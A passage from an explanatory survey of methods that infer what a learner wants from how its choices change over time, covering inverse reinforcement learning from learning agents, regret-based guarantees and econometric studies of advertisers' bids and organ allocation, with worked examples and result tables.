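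| Walk and have soup | −1 | −1 | −1.43 |

The last column omits the divergence term, as an observer would if they thought the learner had finished learning. That observer undervalues both harbour lunches, because the learner decided how often to walk when she was still picking her harbour lunch at random. Her new policy at the station does not yet reflect how well she now chooses at the harbour.

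Shaping is harmless while the environment stays the same, but Jacq and colleagues warn that it may cause harm if the effects of actions change. If the true reward depends only on the situation and actions have predictable effects, the observer can remove the shaping and recover the reward up to a constant.

The derivation also assumes that the learner knows exactly how good each action is under its old policy. The newcomer in the example has not found her best route, but she already values fish and soup correctly. Someone who has never tasted the fish, or who had one bad piece, would change her policy based on a mistaken value, and the formula would return that mistaken value as her reward.

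### From records of behaviour to a reward

In practice, the observer sees only the learner's actions at each stage. Jacq and colleagues first use these actions to estimate each stage's policy, then estimate the divergence between each policy and the next. Each pair of consecutive stages gives its own version of the reward, with its own shaping. Finally, they find one reward function that fits all the versions, allowing a different shaping term for each pair.

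In large environments, this fitting can settle on a reward that works only for the recorded situations. Jacq and colleagues therefore start the fitting from a reward under which the learner's last recorded behaviour scores well.

The method was tested by training a program on the inferred reward and scoring it on the true one. In a small grid, the observer was given the exact form of a random policy and of the improved policy that immediately followed it. The random policy scored −19.7 and the improved one 0.72, while the program trained on the inferred reward scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

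The observer then worked from 1,000 recorded moves per stage and an incorrect value of α, 0.7 instead of 0.3. When the learner improved as the theory assumes, three stages were enough for the observer's program to score 4.68, while the learner's best score was 4.18. The program also outscored two learners that improved in other ways. It scored slightly less than a learner using Q-learning, a standard method that updates its estimate of an action's value after each trial. The program scored 3.65 and the learner 3.99, a gap well within the variation between runs.

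Four simulated robots provided a harder test. The learners used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm that keeps the policy fixed while it collects each batch of experience. The observer saw 2,048 moves from each stage. On a scale where the first recorded policy scores 0 and the last scores 1, the observer's program scored 1.54 on the jointed arm Reacher, 1.40 on the two-legged HalfCheetah, and 1.53 on the four-legged Ant.

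On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored −0.99, far worse than the learner's first recorded policy. Hopper often falls over early in training and then stays on the ground. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the observer may have inferred that the learner wanted to lie there, but they did not test this.

Scoring better than the learner does not mean that the inferred reward is correct. The program began by copying the learner's last recorded policy and trained for another two million steps, so any reward that roughly favoured moving forwards might have been enough to outperform a learner that the researchers had stopped early.

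### Learners that take small steps

A learner may instead change its policy a little at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) presents a method called LOGEL, which assumes that the learner moves its policy's parameters along the gradient, the direction that increases its expected reward fastest.

They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance moved and the effort used. The weights w are what the observer wants to know. For each stage t, let Gₜ be a table of how much a small change in each parameter would change the expected total of each feature. The learner's next change of parameters, Δₜ, should then be

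Δₜ = hₜ Gₜ w

where hₜ is the size of the step. The observer works out the parameters at each stage by imitation, choosing those that make the recorded actions most probable. It estimates Gₜ from the same records. Finally, it looks for the weights and step sizes that minimise the sum of squared errors

Σₜ ‖Δₜ − hₜ Gₜ w‖²

If the step sizes are known, this is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution for the weights w. If they are unknown, the observer alternates between solving for w and the step sizes until both stop changing.

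The same change in behaviour can imply a very different reward under this rule. Suppose the newcomer's policy has one parameter, θ, the log odds that she picks café A over café B. If p is the probability that she picks A and d is how much more A is worth to her, her expected reward rises at a rate of p(1 − p)d per unit of θ. This rate is 0.25d when p is 50%. When she moves from 50% to 73%, θ rises by about 1. With a step size of h, the observer concludes that h × 0.25 × d = 1, so d is 4 if h is 1. Under the rule of Jacq and colleagues, with α = 1, the same shift implied a difference of 1.

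A further stage could help the observer tell the two rules apart. If the newcomer took another gradient step of the same size, she would choose café A 86% of the time. Under the other rule she would stay at 73%, because the cafés' values have not changed.

If the step size is unknown, the observer can't recover the scale of the rewards, because a learner with twice the rewards and half the step size behaves in exactly the same way. Ramponi and colleagues rescale the true and inferred weights before comparing them.

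They also prove an upper bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded journeys per stage. Watching more stages reduces only part of this bound. In their grid simulation, the inferred weights came close to the true ones with five 20-move journeys per stage, provided the observer saw enough stages and knew the policy parameters.

### How LOGEL compared with the earlier method

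In a second test, the observer had to infer the parameters too. The grid had five regions, with rewards of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. Ramponi and colleagues used four kinds of learner: one followed the gradient, one used Q-learning, and two used the soft updates from the earlier study. LOGEL recovered the weights for all four, although only one learned as the method assumes. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed with the gradient learner and needed more stages than LOGEL for two of the others.

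On Reacher and Hopper, the learners again used PPO, which does not follow the plain gradient. The observer watched steps 10 to 20, because the earlier ones were too noisy. LOGEL found a useful reward for both robots, though programs trained on its Reacher reward learned more slowly. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on Hopper, as it had in their own study.

The Hopper comparison favoured LOGEL. Ramponi and colleagues gave it two features: the distance between the robot's last and current positions, and the square of the action. Since the robot's task was to move forwards, the observer had little left to discover. The earlier method had to learn its reward function with a neural network. One of the paper's NeurIPS (2020) referees thought this could easily explain the difference in results.

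The referees also asked why an observer should study early behaviour when it could imitate the learner's later, better behaviour. The published version added a comparison with imitation. Imitation copies the last recorded policy, including its faults, but is hard to outperform if the learner had nearly finished learning.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

LOGEL works only if someone has chosen suitable features. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which can represent a much wider range of reward functions. They still assume that the learner takes gradient steps, and they also assume that the observer knows the step size.

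If a learner updates its policy after every journey, the observer never sees two journeys from the same policy. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore group consecutive journeys into bundles and estimate one policy per bundle. Larger bundles contain more data but mix policies that differ more, so the best size depends on how fast the learner's policy changes.

In one experiment, a learner made 5,000 journeys of 15 moves across a grid of 49 squares, and the observer grouped them into 333 bundles of 15 journeys. A program trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 50 bundles, or 750 journeys, were enough to show the reward's rough shape. The estimates varied most for squares the learner rarely visited.

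The observer does not need to know exactly how the learner's network is built, but a poor guess can worsen the results. When the observer's network had 32 internal units instead of the learner's 16, the average fell to 46.9. Networks with different parameters can also produce the same behaviour, which makes it hard to measure how far the learner's parameters moved. Sivakumar and colleagues reduce this problem by using only the last layer of each estimated network.

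They prove a bound on the error of each estimated policy, but it is too loose to be useful for their own experiment, so the evidence that the method works comes from the simulation. With their discount factor of 0.999 and bundles of 15, the bound is below 1, the largest error possible, only if the policy changes by less than about 1/56,000 from one journey to the next. At that rate, no action's probability could change by more than nine percentage points in 5,000 journeys, which is hardly enough to learn a route from scratch.

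### Assuming only that later is better

Instead of specifying an update rule, an observer can assume only that the learner's later behaviour is better than its earlier behaviour. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method that learns a reward function from ranked recordings. The recordings need to include only the situations that followed the demonstrator's actions, not the actions themselves.

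T-REX gives each situation a reward and adds up the rewards over a recording. If two recordings have totals J₁ and J₂, the model's probability that the second is better is

exp(J₂) ÷ (exp(J₁) + exp(J₂))

The method adjusts the rewards to make the given ranking as probable as possible. This can reveal what the higher-ranked recordings have more of, such as forward movement, and a program can then pursue that feature further than the demonstrator did.

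Most of the study used rankings based on true scores or on people's judgements. Brown and colleagues tested time order only on three simulated robots that were learning with PPO. They compared the distance travelled by programs trained on rewards from each kind of ranking:

| Robot and recordings used | Best recording | Reward from true ranking | Reward from time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
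| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

The program that used time order travelled further than the best recording in seven of the eight cases. It failed badly in the eighth, but so did the program that used the true ranking. The researchers had used the true scores to decide which recordings to include, which gave the observer some help. When Ramponi and colleagues later ran T-REX with time order, it worked on Hopper and failed on Reacher.

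The method can tolerate some setbacks in the learner's progress. In a separate test on Hopper, Brown and colleagues swapped recordings in the true ranking and found that T-REX still worked when up to about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

Inferring rewards from improvement is more vulnerable to changes in behaviour that have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose a newcomer starts eating soup in October because the weather turns cold. An observer who assumes that her later lunches are better will infer that she prefers soup to the salads she ate in August. If she also walks faster as she gets to know the streets, the observer could wrongly conclude that she enjoys walking fast.

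Time order also gives little information about how strong a preference is. If a reward function puts every pair of recordings in the right order, doubling all its values makes the ranking more probable under the model, so the size of the inferred rewards depends on when the fitting stops.

### Would this work for people?

All these tests of learning over time used programs as the learners. Brown and colleagues used recordings of beginners playing Atari games, but they ranked the recordings by score and did not follow any player's progress. Ramponi and colleagues cite evidence that human learning resembles gradient steps, but one of the NeurIPS referees still wanted a test on data from people, or from a realistic simulation of how people learn.

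People's behaviour often gets worse before it gets better. A driver who tries braking later may spin off several times before her lap times improve. Jacq and colleagues assume that each new policy is better than the last, and T-REX relies on this holding for most pairs. LOGEL allows for setbacks only when the learner moves in the right direction but goes too far. If bad luck has given the driver a false idea of which line is faster, her steps will follow the wrong gradient. Watching more stages averages out such errors only if they don't all point the same way, and the hot stove effect shows that a learner's errors can be biased in one direction.

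Getting enough data is also an obstacle. A simulated robot can make 2,048 moves without changing its policy. Someone who eats out once a day would take more than five years to make as many choices, and would keep learning throughout. Jacq and colleagues acknowledge that inference is harder when the learner updates after every action. Driving, typing and computer games are more promising, because people make many small decisions quickly and return to similar situations.

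Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions, usually in exchange for other requirements or weaker results. LOGEL does not require the learner to improve steadily, but it needs known features. Sivakumar and colleagues remove the need for known features, but their method requires the step size. For a demonstrator who has finished learning, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives error guarantees for estimating rewards from a fixed Boltzmann policy, and these are not tied to a particular kind of neural network. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume no update rule, only that the learner has no regret in the long run. This is enough to find the best action but not the whole reward function.

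## What can be guaranteed without knowing how the person learns?

The methods described so far require the observer to know something about how the learner turns experience into choices, such as the UCB rule or the size of a gradient step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from the choices alone, assuming only that the learner improves.

### Two kinds of improvement

One way to make this precise is to assume the person is a no-regret learner, meaning her total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T. This assumption doesn't specify whether or how she explores.

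The paper's other model is a Boltzmann learner, who estimates what each option is worth and applies Boltzmann choice to the estimates, with a fixed β. If eₜ is the largest error in her estimates in round t, the model assumes that

e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T ≤ f(T)

where f(T) again grows more slowly than T. A natural case is f(T) proportional to √T. If her estimates are averages of past results, their errors shrink roughly as 1/√t, and those errors add up to about 2√T.

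The two models hardly overlap, because a Boltzmann learner keeps choosing worse options even after she knows what they are worth. Suppose three cafés are worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to her and β stays at 1. Once she has learned these values, she divides her lunches 41%, 34% and 25%, and so averages 0.19 less per lunch than if she always chose the best café. This loss doesn't shrink with time. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* that β has to rise over time if average regret is to vanish.

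### Three standards of success

In each round, the observer makes a new guess at the reward function. The observer succeeds if the average error of these guesses shrinks to zero, and the paper measures the error in three ways.

Under the most lenient standard, the observer only has to identify the best option, and the error is the gap of the option that looks best under the guessed rewards. Under a stricter standard, the observer has to recover the learner's eventual Boltzmann policy, and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies implied by the guessed and true rewards. Under the strictest, the observer has to recover the whole reward function, and the error is the largest mistake in any single option's reward. An observer who met this last standard could recommend another café if the newcomer's favourite closed.

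| What the observer has to find | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Open |
| The Boltzmann policy | Impossible | Open |
| The whole reward function | Impossible | Possible |

For the open cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method keeps the total divergence below a constant times β√(KT), where K is the number of options. They show that meeting the second standard would imply meeting the first. The conjecture can hold only for learners whose estimates improve at least that fast, because an observer can't find out what the learner wants before her behaviour reflects it.

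### Copying the last choice

For a no-regret learner, the observer can find the best action by guessing that it is whatever she did last. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. On the first day, the observer has seen nothing and guesses blindly, which costs at most 1. On each later day t, the guess is the café she chose the day before, so the observer's loss is that café's gap. Adding these up gives

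total loss ≤ 1 + gap(a₁) + gap(a₂) + … + gap(a_{T−1}) ≤ 1 + f(T)

where aₜ is her choice on day t. The observer makes the same mistakes as the learner, one day late. For the newcomer whose thirty lunches cost her 3.2 in regret, the observer's loss is at most 4.2, or 0.14 per lunch.

This limits the total loss, but the recommendation on any particular day may be poor. If she tried the station café yesterday out of curiosity, the observer recommends it today. For a single recommendation at the end, the observer can choose the café she visited most. She went to the bakery twenty times, and her total loss from those visits is at most 3.2, so the bakery is at most 3.2/20 = 0.16 worse than the best café.

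The paper extends the rule to tasks with several situations by copying the learner's latest action in each one. It states that the total loss is then at most f(T) plus the number of situations. The added term allows each blind guess to lose at most one round's reward, but a guess can lose more when an action has lasting effects. Suppose the first choice is between two roads, one of which leads to a town with no cafés and no way back. A learner who takes the other road has no regret. An observer who guesses before seeing her choose may pick the wrong road and, by the paper's own measure, lose the reward from every later lunch as well.

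### Why the size of a preference stays hidden

Suppose a woman can eat at any of three cafés, and she chooses the bakery every day from her first day in town. Her choices fit a reward function that gives each café 1/3, because then no choice is a mistake. They also fit one that gives the bakery 1 and the others 0, and she has no regret under either function.

The two functions assign the bakery values that differ by 2/3. Whatever value the observer guesses for it, the errors under the two functions add up to at least 2/3. The average error over the whole record is therefore at least 1/3 under one of them, however long the record is. The Boltzmann policies also differ, so no guess can match both. With β at 1, the flat function gives each café a one-third chance of being chosen, while the other gives the bakery 58% and each of the rest 21%.

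This proof relies on a lucky woman who never explores. A learner who has to do well whatever the cafés are worth must explore, and Guo and colleagues showed that an observer can estimate the gaps if such a learner follows UCB. But the negative result holds even without the woman's luck. An explore-then-commit learner has no regret in the long run under any rewards, and her choices don't reveal the sizes of the gaps. An observer who knows only that the learner is no-regret can't rule out that she is using explore-then-commit.

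### Are people no-regret learners?

*Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) reports an experiment in which 326 people each made 90 choices on a grid of 100 squares and saw how many points each choice earned. A straight line best fitted the growth of regret for 59% of them, meaning they kept losing points at a steady rate. A logarithm, the pattern of an efficient learner, fitted best for 22%, and a power curve for 19%.

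The task was hard because nobody had time to try every square. The three patterns were indistinguishable for about the first thirty choices, and some people whose regret grew in a straight line might have improved later. Averaged over everyone, total regret grew roughly as the number of choices to the power 0.9. If that continued, regret per choice would eventually approach zero, but halving it would take about a thousand times as many choices.

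The bound for copying the last choice holds even if the learner's regret never levels off, because the proof only compares the observer's loss with the learner's. But if she settles on the wrong café, the observer will too.

### Turning frequencies into rewards

A Boltzmann learner with fixed β never stops visiting any café, so her choices keep providing evidence about all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an averaging estimator, which treats the share of choices that each option has received so far as if it were the final Boltzmann policy. If p(a) is the share for option a, then

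estimated reward of a = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all options) + a constant

If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10% and β is 1, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96, with the constant added to each. The differences between them are the same as they would be for a noisy optimizer who had known the cafés all along.

The estimator doesn't use the order of the choices. It still works because her early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record, while her later choices settle into a stable pattern. It would fail for the man who split his first ten lunches between two cafés and then always ate at A, because he stopped making errors.

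The paper's bound on the error in round t has two parts. With probability at least 1 − ε, the error is below

(2 / βκ) × √(2 log(2K(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)) + (1/κ) × f(t − 1)/(t − 1)

The first part comes from chance in her choices, and the second from the errors in her own estimates. If f(T) is proportional to √T and κ does not shrink, the total error grows only as √T, apart from a logarithm, so the average error per round goes to zero. In a long record the first part is then larger, so most of the observer's error would come from inferring her estimates from her choices rather than from errors in the estimates themselves.

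The number κ is the smallest share of choices that any option has received, or its smallest true probability if that is lower. Dividing by κ makes the bound much worse when she rarely chooses some option. Suppose one café is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. In the long run, she chooses each of the others 21% of the time if β is 1, but only 0.7% of the time if β is 5. The first part of the bound also contains 1/β, but it is still about six times as large when β is 5. Her preferences are harder to infer when she chooses more reliably, much as an efficient learner's are in the inverse bandit problem.

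The bound is also loose. For the shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, with ε at 0.05, its first part is still about 3 after a thousand lunches, which is more than the difference between the best café and the worst. If those thousand choices were independent draws, the sampling error in the difference between the second-best café and the worst would be only about 0.12. The bound also does not cover the period before she has tried every option, which could be very long for someone choosing among thousands of films.

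The open entries in the table are already partly settled. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the option that looks best is at most 2e worse than the best one, and the two Boltzmann policies are also close. The averaging estimator therefore meets all three standards in the long run, provided κ stays above some positive number. The conjectured bound would not get worse when the learner neglects an option.

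Using the order of the choices would help less than one might expect here. If the learner's errors shrink as 1/√t, using only the second half of the record reduces the average error in the observer's estimates by about 41%, but halving the number of choices raises the sampling error by about the same percentage.

### What if people become more consistent?

The Boltzmann guarantee depends most on β staying fixed. A person who becomes more consistent with practice will go less often to the cafés she likes less, and the averaging estimator will overestimate how much she dislikes them. The guarantee also requires the observer to know β.

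If she becomes consistent too soon, an unlucky start can make her keep choosing a worse option, as can happen to a greedy learner. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that this can happen if β rises faster than 2 log t from the start. She then fits neither model, because her regret keeps growing in proportion to time and one of her estimates stays wrong.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that an option gives exactly the same reward every time, and leave random rewards as an open question. Random rewards, such as a lunch that is good one day and bad the next, seem to do little harm to the proofs, which use only the gaps and the errors in the learner's estimates. But they make the assumptions harder for her to satisfy, because one visit to each café would no longer tell her everything, as it would with fixed rewards.

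### Paying the learner to reveal more

An observer who can add payments to the learner's rewards can learn the gaps from any no-regret learner, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*. Suppose the app offers the newcomer a voucher worth 1 at every café. After each lunch, it lowers the voucher at the café she chose and raises the others slightly, keeping the total constant. If the bakery, harbour and station are worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to her, the average vouchers approach 0.77, 0.97 and 1.27. These averages make the three cafés equally attractive to her, so the differences between them equal the gaps.

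A learner responds to what she has experienced so far, including earlier vouchers, and may take a long time to react to a new one. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the average over the whole record instead of raising the harbour voucher until she switches.

The method needs a stronger assumption than the one that led to the impossibility result. The learner must have no regret however the payments change, so a woman who eats at the bakery whatever the vouchers are worth does not qualify. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and in this example the average voucher is worth more than a lunch at the bakery. The method still leaves the overall level of the rewards unknown, as does *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), which also uses payments.

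Interacting with a learner without paying it may not be enough. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a repeated game in which a player can influence a no-regret learner only through its own moves. Even if the player knows that the learner has one of two possible sets of payoffs, no strategy guarantees the result the player could have achieved by knowing which set is correct. The paper shows that the player can succeed in two cases where it knows something about the learner's update rule.

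### Keeping every reward function that fits

Another approach is to keep every reward function that is consistent with the behaviour, known as the feasible reward set, instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) applies this to an optimal demonstrator together with others who make mistakes. If the expert chooses A over B, then A is at least as good as B. If someone else chooses B, and the observer knows that this person loses at most 0.2 by doing so, then A is better by at most 0.2. The second person's behaviour adds information only when it differs from the expert's.

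Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the assumption of an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far their behaviour can fall short of optimal. The observer keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

The demonstrators must share the same preferences, but an observer could treat one learner at different stages as several demonstrators. Suppose a newcomer splits her first month's lunches evenly between cafés A and B, and eats at A 95% of the time in her sixth month. The observer knows that she lost at most 0.1 per lunch on average in the first month and 0.02 in the sixth. Let d be how much better A is than B. In the first month she lost half the difference between the cafés, so d lies between −0.2 and 0.2. In the sixth she lost 5% of the difference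 if A is better, or 95% if B is, so d lies between about −0.02 and 0.4. Combining the sixth month's lower limit with the first month's upper limit puts d between about −0.02 and 0.2, so B can be only slightly better than A, if it is better at all.

A limit on regret gives the same kind of constraint, and economists have used such limits to estimate what bidders value. If the newcomer choosing among three cafés lost at most 3.2 in total, then the harbour's gap is at most 3.2/6, or 0.53, because she went there six times. The station's gap is at most 3.2/4, or 0.8, because she went there four times. The true gaps were 0.2 and 0.5. An observer of a no-regret learner can therefore sometimes learn more than which option is best, but only if the observer knows the actual limit on her regret and she visited the other options.

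These constraints never show that a gap is large, because the flat reward function is always feasible. Kim and colleagues therefore select the feasible function under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy, such as choosing at random, by the most. This is a reasonable way to get a usable answer, but the demonstrators' behaviour does not itself justify choosing that function over the other feasible ones.

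In a test of the method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. With one demonstrator, the true best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred rewards by 0.389, and with 20 demonstrators the shortfall was 0.043. For a method that treats the demonstrators as noisy optimizers, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method infers higher rewards for whatever the demonstrators did most often, and most of them ignored any given portal.

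In a second test, a small language model learned to judge answers to arithmetic tasks from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools correctly. On average, it preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% under the noisy-optimizer method.

The demonstrators in both tests had fixed skills. The observer also needs a way to set the declared limits. For a learner, the limit is her average loss, which nobody can calculate without knowing her preferences. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results. If café A were really better by 0.5, the newcomer would have lost 0.25 per lunch in her first month. A declared limit of 0.1 would then rule out her true reward function, and data from later months could not restore it, because each new constraint can only remove reward functions.

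## What has been learned from the choices of real people who were learning?

Researchers have tested most of the methods in the last three sections only on computer programs. Their records of people and firms who were learning come mainly from advertising auctions, hospitals and supermarkets. For nearly all of these records, nobody knows what the learners wanted, so researchers can check only whether a model fits their choices or predicts later ones. The main exception is a laboratory experiment in which the experimenters decided what each outcome was worth to each player.

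### What is a click worth to an advertiser?

When someone uses a search engine, advertisers compete for places beside the results. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and higher bids win higher places, which attract more clicks. Under the usual rule, the generalized second-price auction, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place each time someone clicks. The search engine sees the bids but not each advertiser's value, which is how much a click is worth to the advertiser.

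Economists usually infer an advertiser's value from its bids by assuming an equilibrium, in which each advertiser's bid is the best reply to all the others. They then find the value that would make the observed bid the best one. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, argue that the equilibrium assumption is unrealistic in a market where advertisers keep adding and removing advertisements and adjusting their bids. They assume only that the advertiser has low regret, meaning that no single fixed bid would have done much better over the whole record. Bidders in equilibrium have no regret, but a learner can also reach low regret without being in equilibrium.

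Low regret alone does not show how much better one café is than another. The search engine has more information, because it can calculate how many clicks any other bid would have won and what they would have cost, so only the value of a click is unknown.

Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks in a week for $100. A higher fixed bid would have won 20 more clicks for an extra $50, or $2.50 each. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth at most $2.50 to it. A lower bid would have lost 30 clicks and saved $45, so a click is worth at least $1.50. If the advertiser may have up to $15 of regret, the upper limit rises to (50 + 15)/20 = $3.25 and the lower limit falls to (45 − 15)/30 = $1.

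In general, a value v is consistent with a regret of at most ε if, for every alternative bid b,

v × ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε

where ΔP(b) is the number of extra clicks that b would have won and ΔC(b) is the extra cost. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs (v, ε) that satisfy this the rationalizable set. It gives a range of values for each level of regret, and the range widens as the permitted regret grows. Under fairly weak conditions, they prove that estimating the set takes only slightly more data than estimating a value under the equilibrium assumption. Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019), in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*, use a similar set of consistent values to predict choices when costs change.

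Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of bids from nine advertisers' accounts on Bing. They picked accounts that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, so the learners were probably programs bidding for companies. Each account had many listings with separate bids. For each listing, the researchers chose the value that made the regret smallest as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

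The average bid was typically about 60% of the inferred value. Almost 30% of the listings in an account were consistent with practically no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. The researchers took this as a sign that the bidders were still learning how to bid on those listings. They did not have the true values, so they could not check the 60% figure or this explanation.

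### An auction with known values

*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) tested the method on data from an experiment. In 24 sessions, groups of five people played advertisers in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. The experimenters randomly gave each player in a group a different value per click: 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. The five ad positions on the page had click rates from 2% to 38%. Players could change their bids at any time, and the experimenters paid them according to their final balance.

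Half the sessions used the generalized second-price rule, and half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true value is always best. Under each rule, players knew their value per click in half the sessions and had to work it out from their earnings in the rest.

The players never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more often as the game went on, even when they knew their value and the best strategy was to bid it. But their regret fell to about 15% of the best possible earnings by the end.

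To estimate a player's value, Nisan and Noti calculated the player's regret in the second half of the game for every possible value from 1 to 60 coins and picked the value with the lowest regret. Under the VCG rule, the typical error was 23.4% of the true value, the same as for the standard method of averaging the player's bids. Under the second-price rule, it was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods, but only the difference from 30.6% was statistically significant. The weaker assumption therefore did not reduce accuracy, although none of the methods was very accurate.

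The largest errors were for players with low values. In the second half of the game, players with a value of 21 coins lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while players with a value of 45 lost less than 6%. Low-value players do best by accepting a place near the bottom, but Nisan and Noti suggest that this feels like losing, so these players kept overbidding to win. Under the second-price rule, the method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average. Under the VCG rule, it also underestimated the highest value.

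Because the experimenters assigned the values at random, differences in skill or personality between the groups can't explain this pattern. The pattern also suggests another explanation for the Bing listings with high regret. Some of those advertisers may have finished learning but had low values compared with their competitors.

### Using the whole regret curve

The value with the lowest regret can be a poor estimate if other values fit almost as well. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, therefore average all the possible values, giving less weight to those that imply more regret:

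estimate = Σ v × exp(−λ × regret(v)) ÷ Σ exp(−λ × regret(v))

The constant λ sets how strongly the method assumes that people avoid regret. If λ is very large, the estimate is the value with the lowest regret. If λ is close to zero, the estimate is the average of all the values the observer considered possible at the start.

They illustrate this with a two-player game from an earlier experiment. One player chooses Up or Down while the opponent chooses Left or Right. Down gives the player 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up gives nothing against Right and an unknown amount x against Left. Over 200 rounds, the opponents chose Left 68% of the time, but the players chose Up only 11% of the time.

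The players earned 9.20 per round. If x were 13, always playing Down would have earned 9.32, so their regret would be 0.12, the lowest for any whole number. Regret rises slowly below that point and almost nine times as fast above it. It is only 0.33 at x = 10 but 2.08 at x = 17. With λ at 3, the weighted average is about 10.2, close to the true value of 10.

Nisan and Noti tested the method on 108 sessions of such games, hiding one payoff at a time. The typical error was 2.3, compared with 3.3 for minimum regret and 3.4 for the equilibrium method. They also applied it to their own auctions, with the following typical errors in coins:

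| Method | VCG rule | Second-price rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 6.5 | 9.7 and 9.9 (two versions) |
| Minimum regret | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Quantal regret | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Guessing the middle value of 33 coins for every player would give an error of 8.5. Under the second-price rule, the equilibrium methods did worse than this guess, and minimum regret did only slightly better. Quantal regret did much better, although part of its advantage probably comes from pulling extreme estimates towards the middle of the range.

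The advantage held for a wide range of λ values but not in every analysis. In some games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same amount. When the researchers used this fact to combine the evidence from both players, minimum regret was more accurate.

### Predicting the next bid

To predict what an advertiser will do, an observer needs to know how it learns as well as what it values. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, studied two weeks of bids by several thousand advertisers on Bing's advertising system. They estimated each advertiser's value by quantal regret, then fitted several learning rules to its earlier bids. One of the most successful was gradient descent:

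next bid = current bid + η × slope

The slope is the rate at which a small increase in the bid would have raised the advertiser's profit in the last hour. The researchers estimated the step size η separately for each advertiser.

They first used 90% of each advertiser's record to predict the last 10%, when conditions were similar. In a harder test, they trained the methods on night-time bids and predicted bids on days when the advertiser bid clearly more than at night. The average errors, as a percentage of the actual bid and leaving out extreme cases, were:

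| Method | Similar conditions | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient rule with an inferred value | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best machine-learning method using past bids only | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| Best reply to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |

The learning model was therefore most useful when conditions changed. But it also used information about clicks and costs during the test period, which the machine-learning methods in this table did not have. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave a neural network the same kind of information, its error in the night-to-day test was only slightly higher than the gradient rule's. Much of the learning model's advantage therefore seems to have come from the extra information.

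The researchers then changed the model so that each advertiser could also value its advertisement's visibility, apart from the clicks it brought. The average error in similar conditions fell from 12.0% to 10.8%, and predictions improved for 68% of advertisers. Many advertisers may therefore want something besides clicks. If so, the original model had the wrong kind of reward function, even though it predicted bids fairly well.

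### Who should receive a liver?

Doctors also learn as they work, but an observer of their decisions can't calculate what every alternative would have led to. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) try to infer how decision-makers' beliefs changed over the years. In a contextual bandit, each option has features that vary from one choice to the next. In their main example, an option is a patient waiting for a liver, and the features describe the patient and how well the organ matches.

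The model gives each feature a weight and values a match by the weighted sum of its features. The decision-maker doesn't know the weights but has a belief about them. They choose by Thompson sampling, and Boltzmann choice adds random error.

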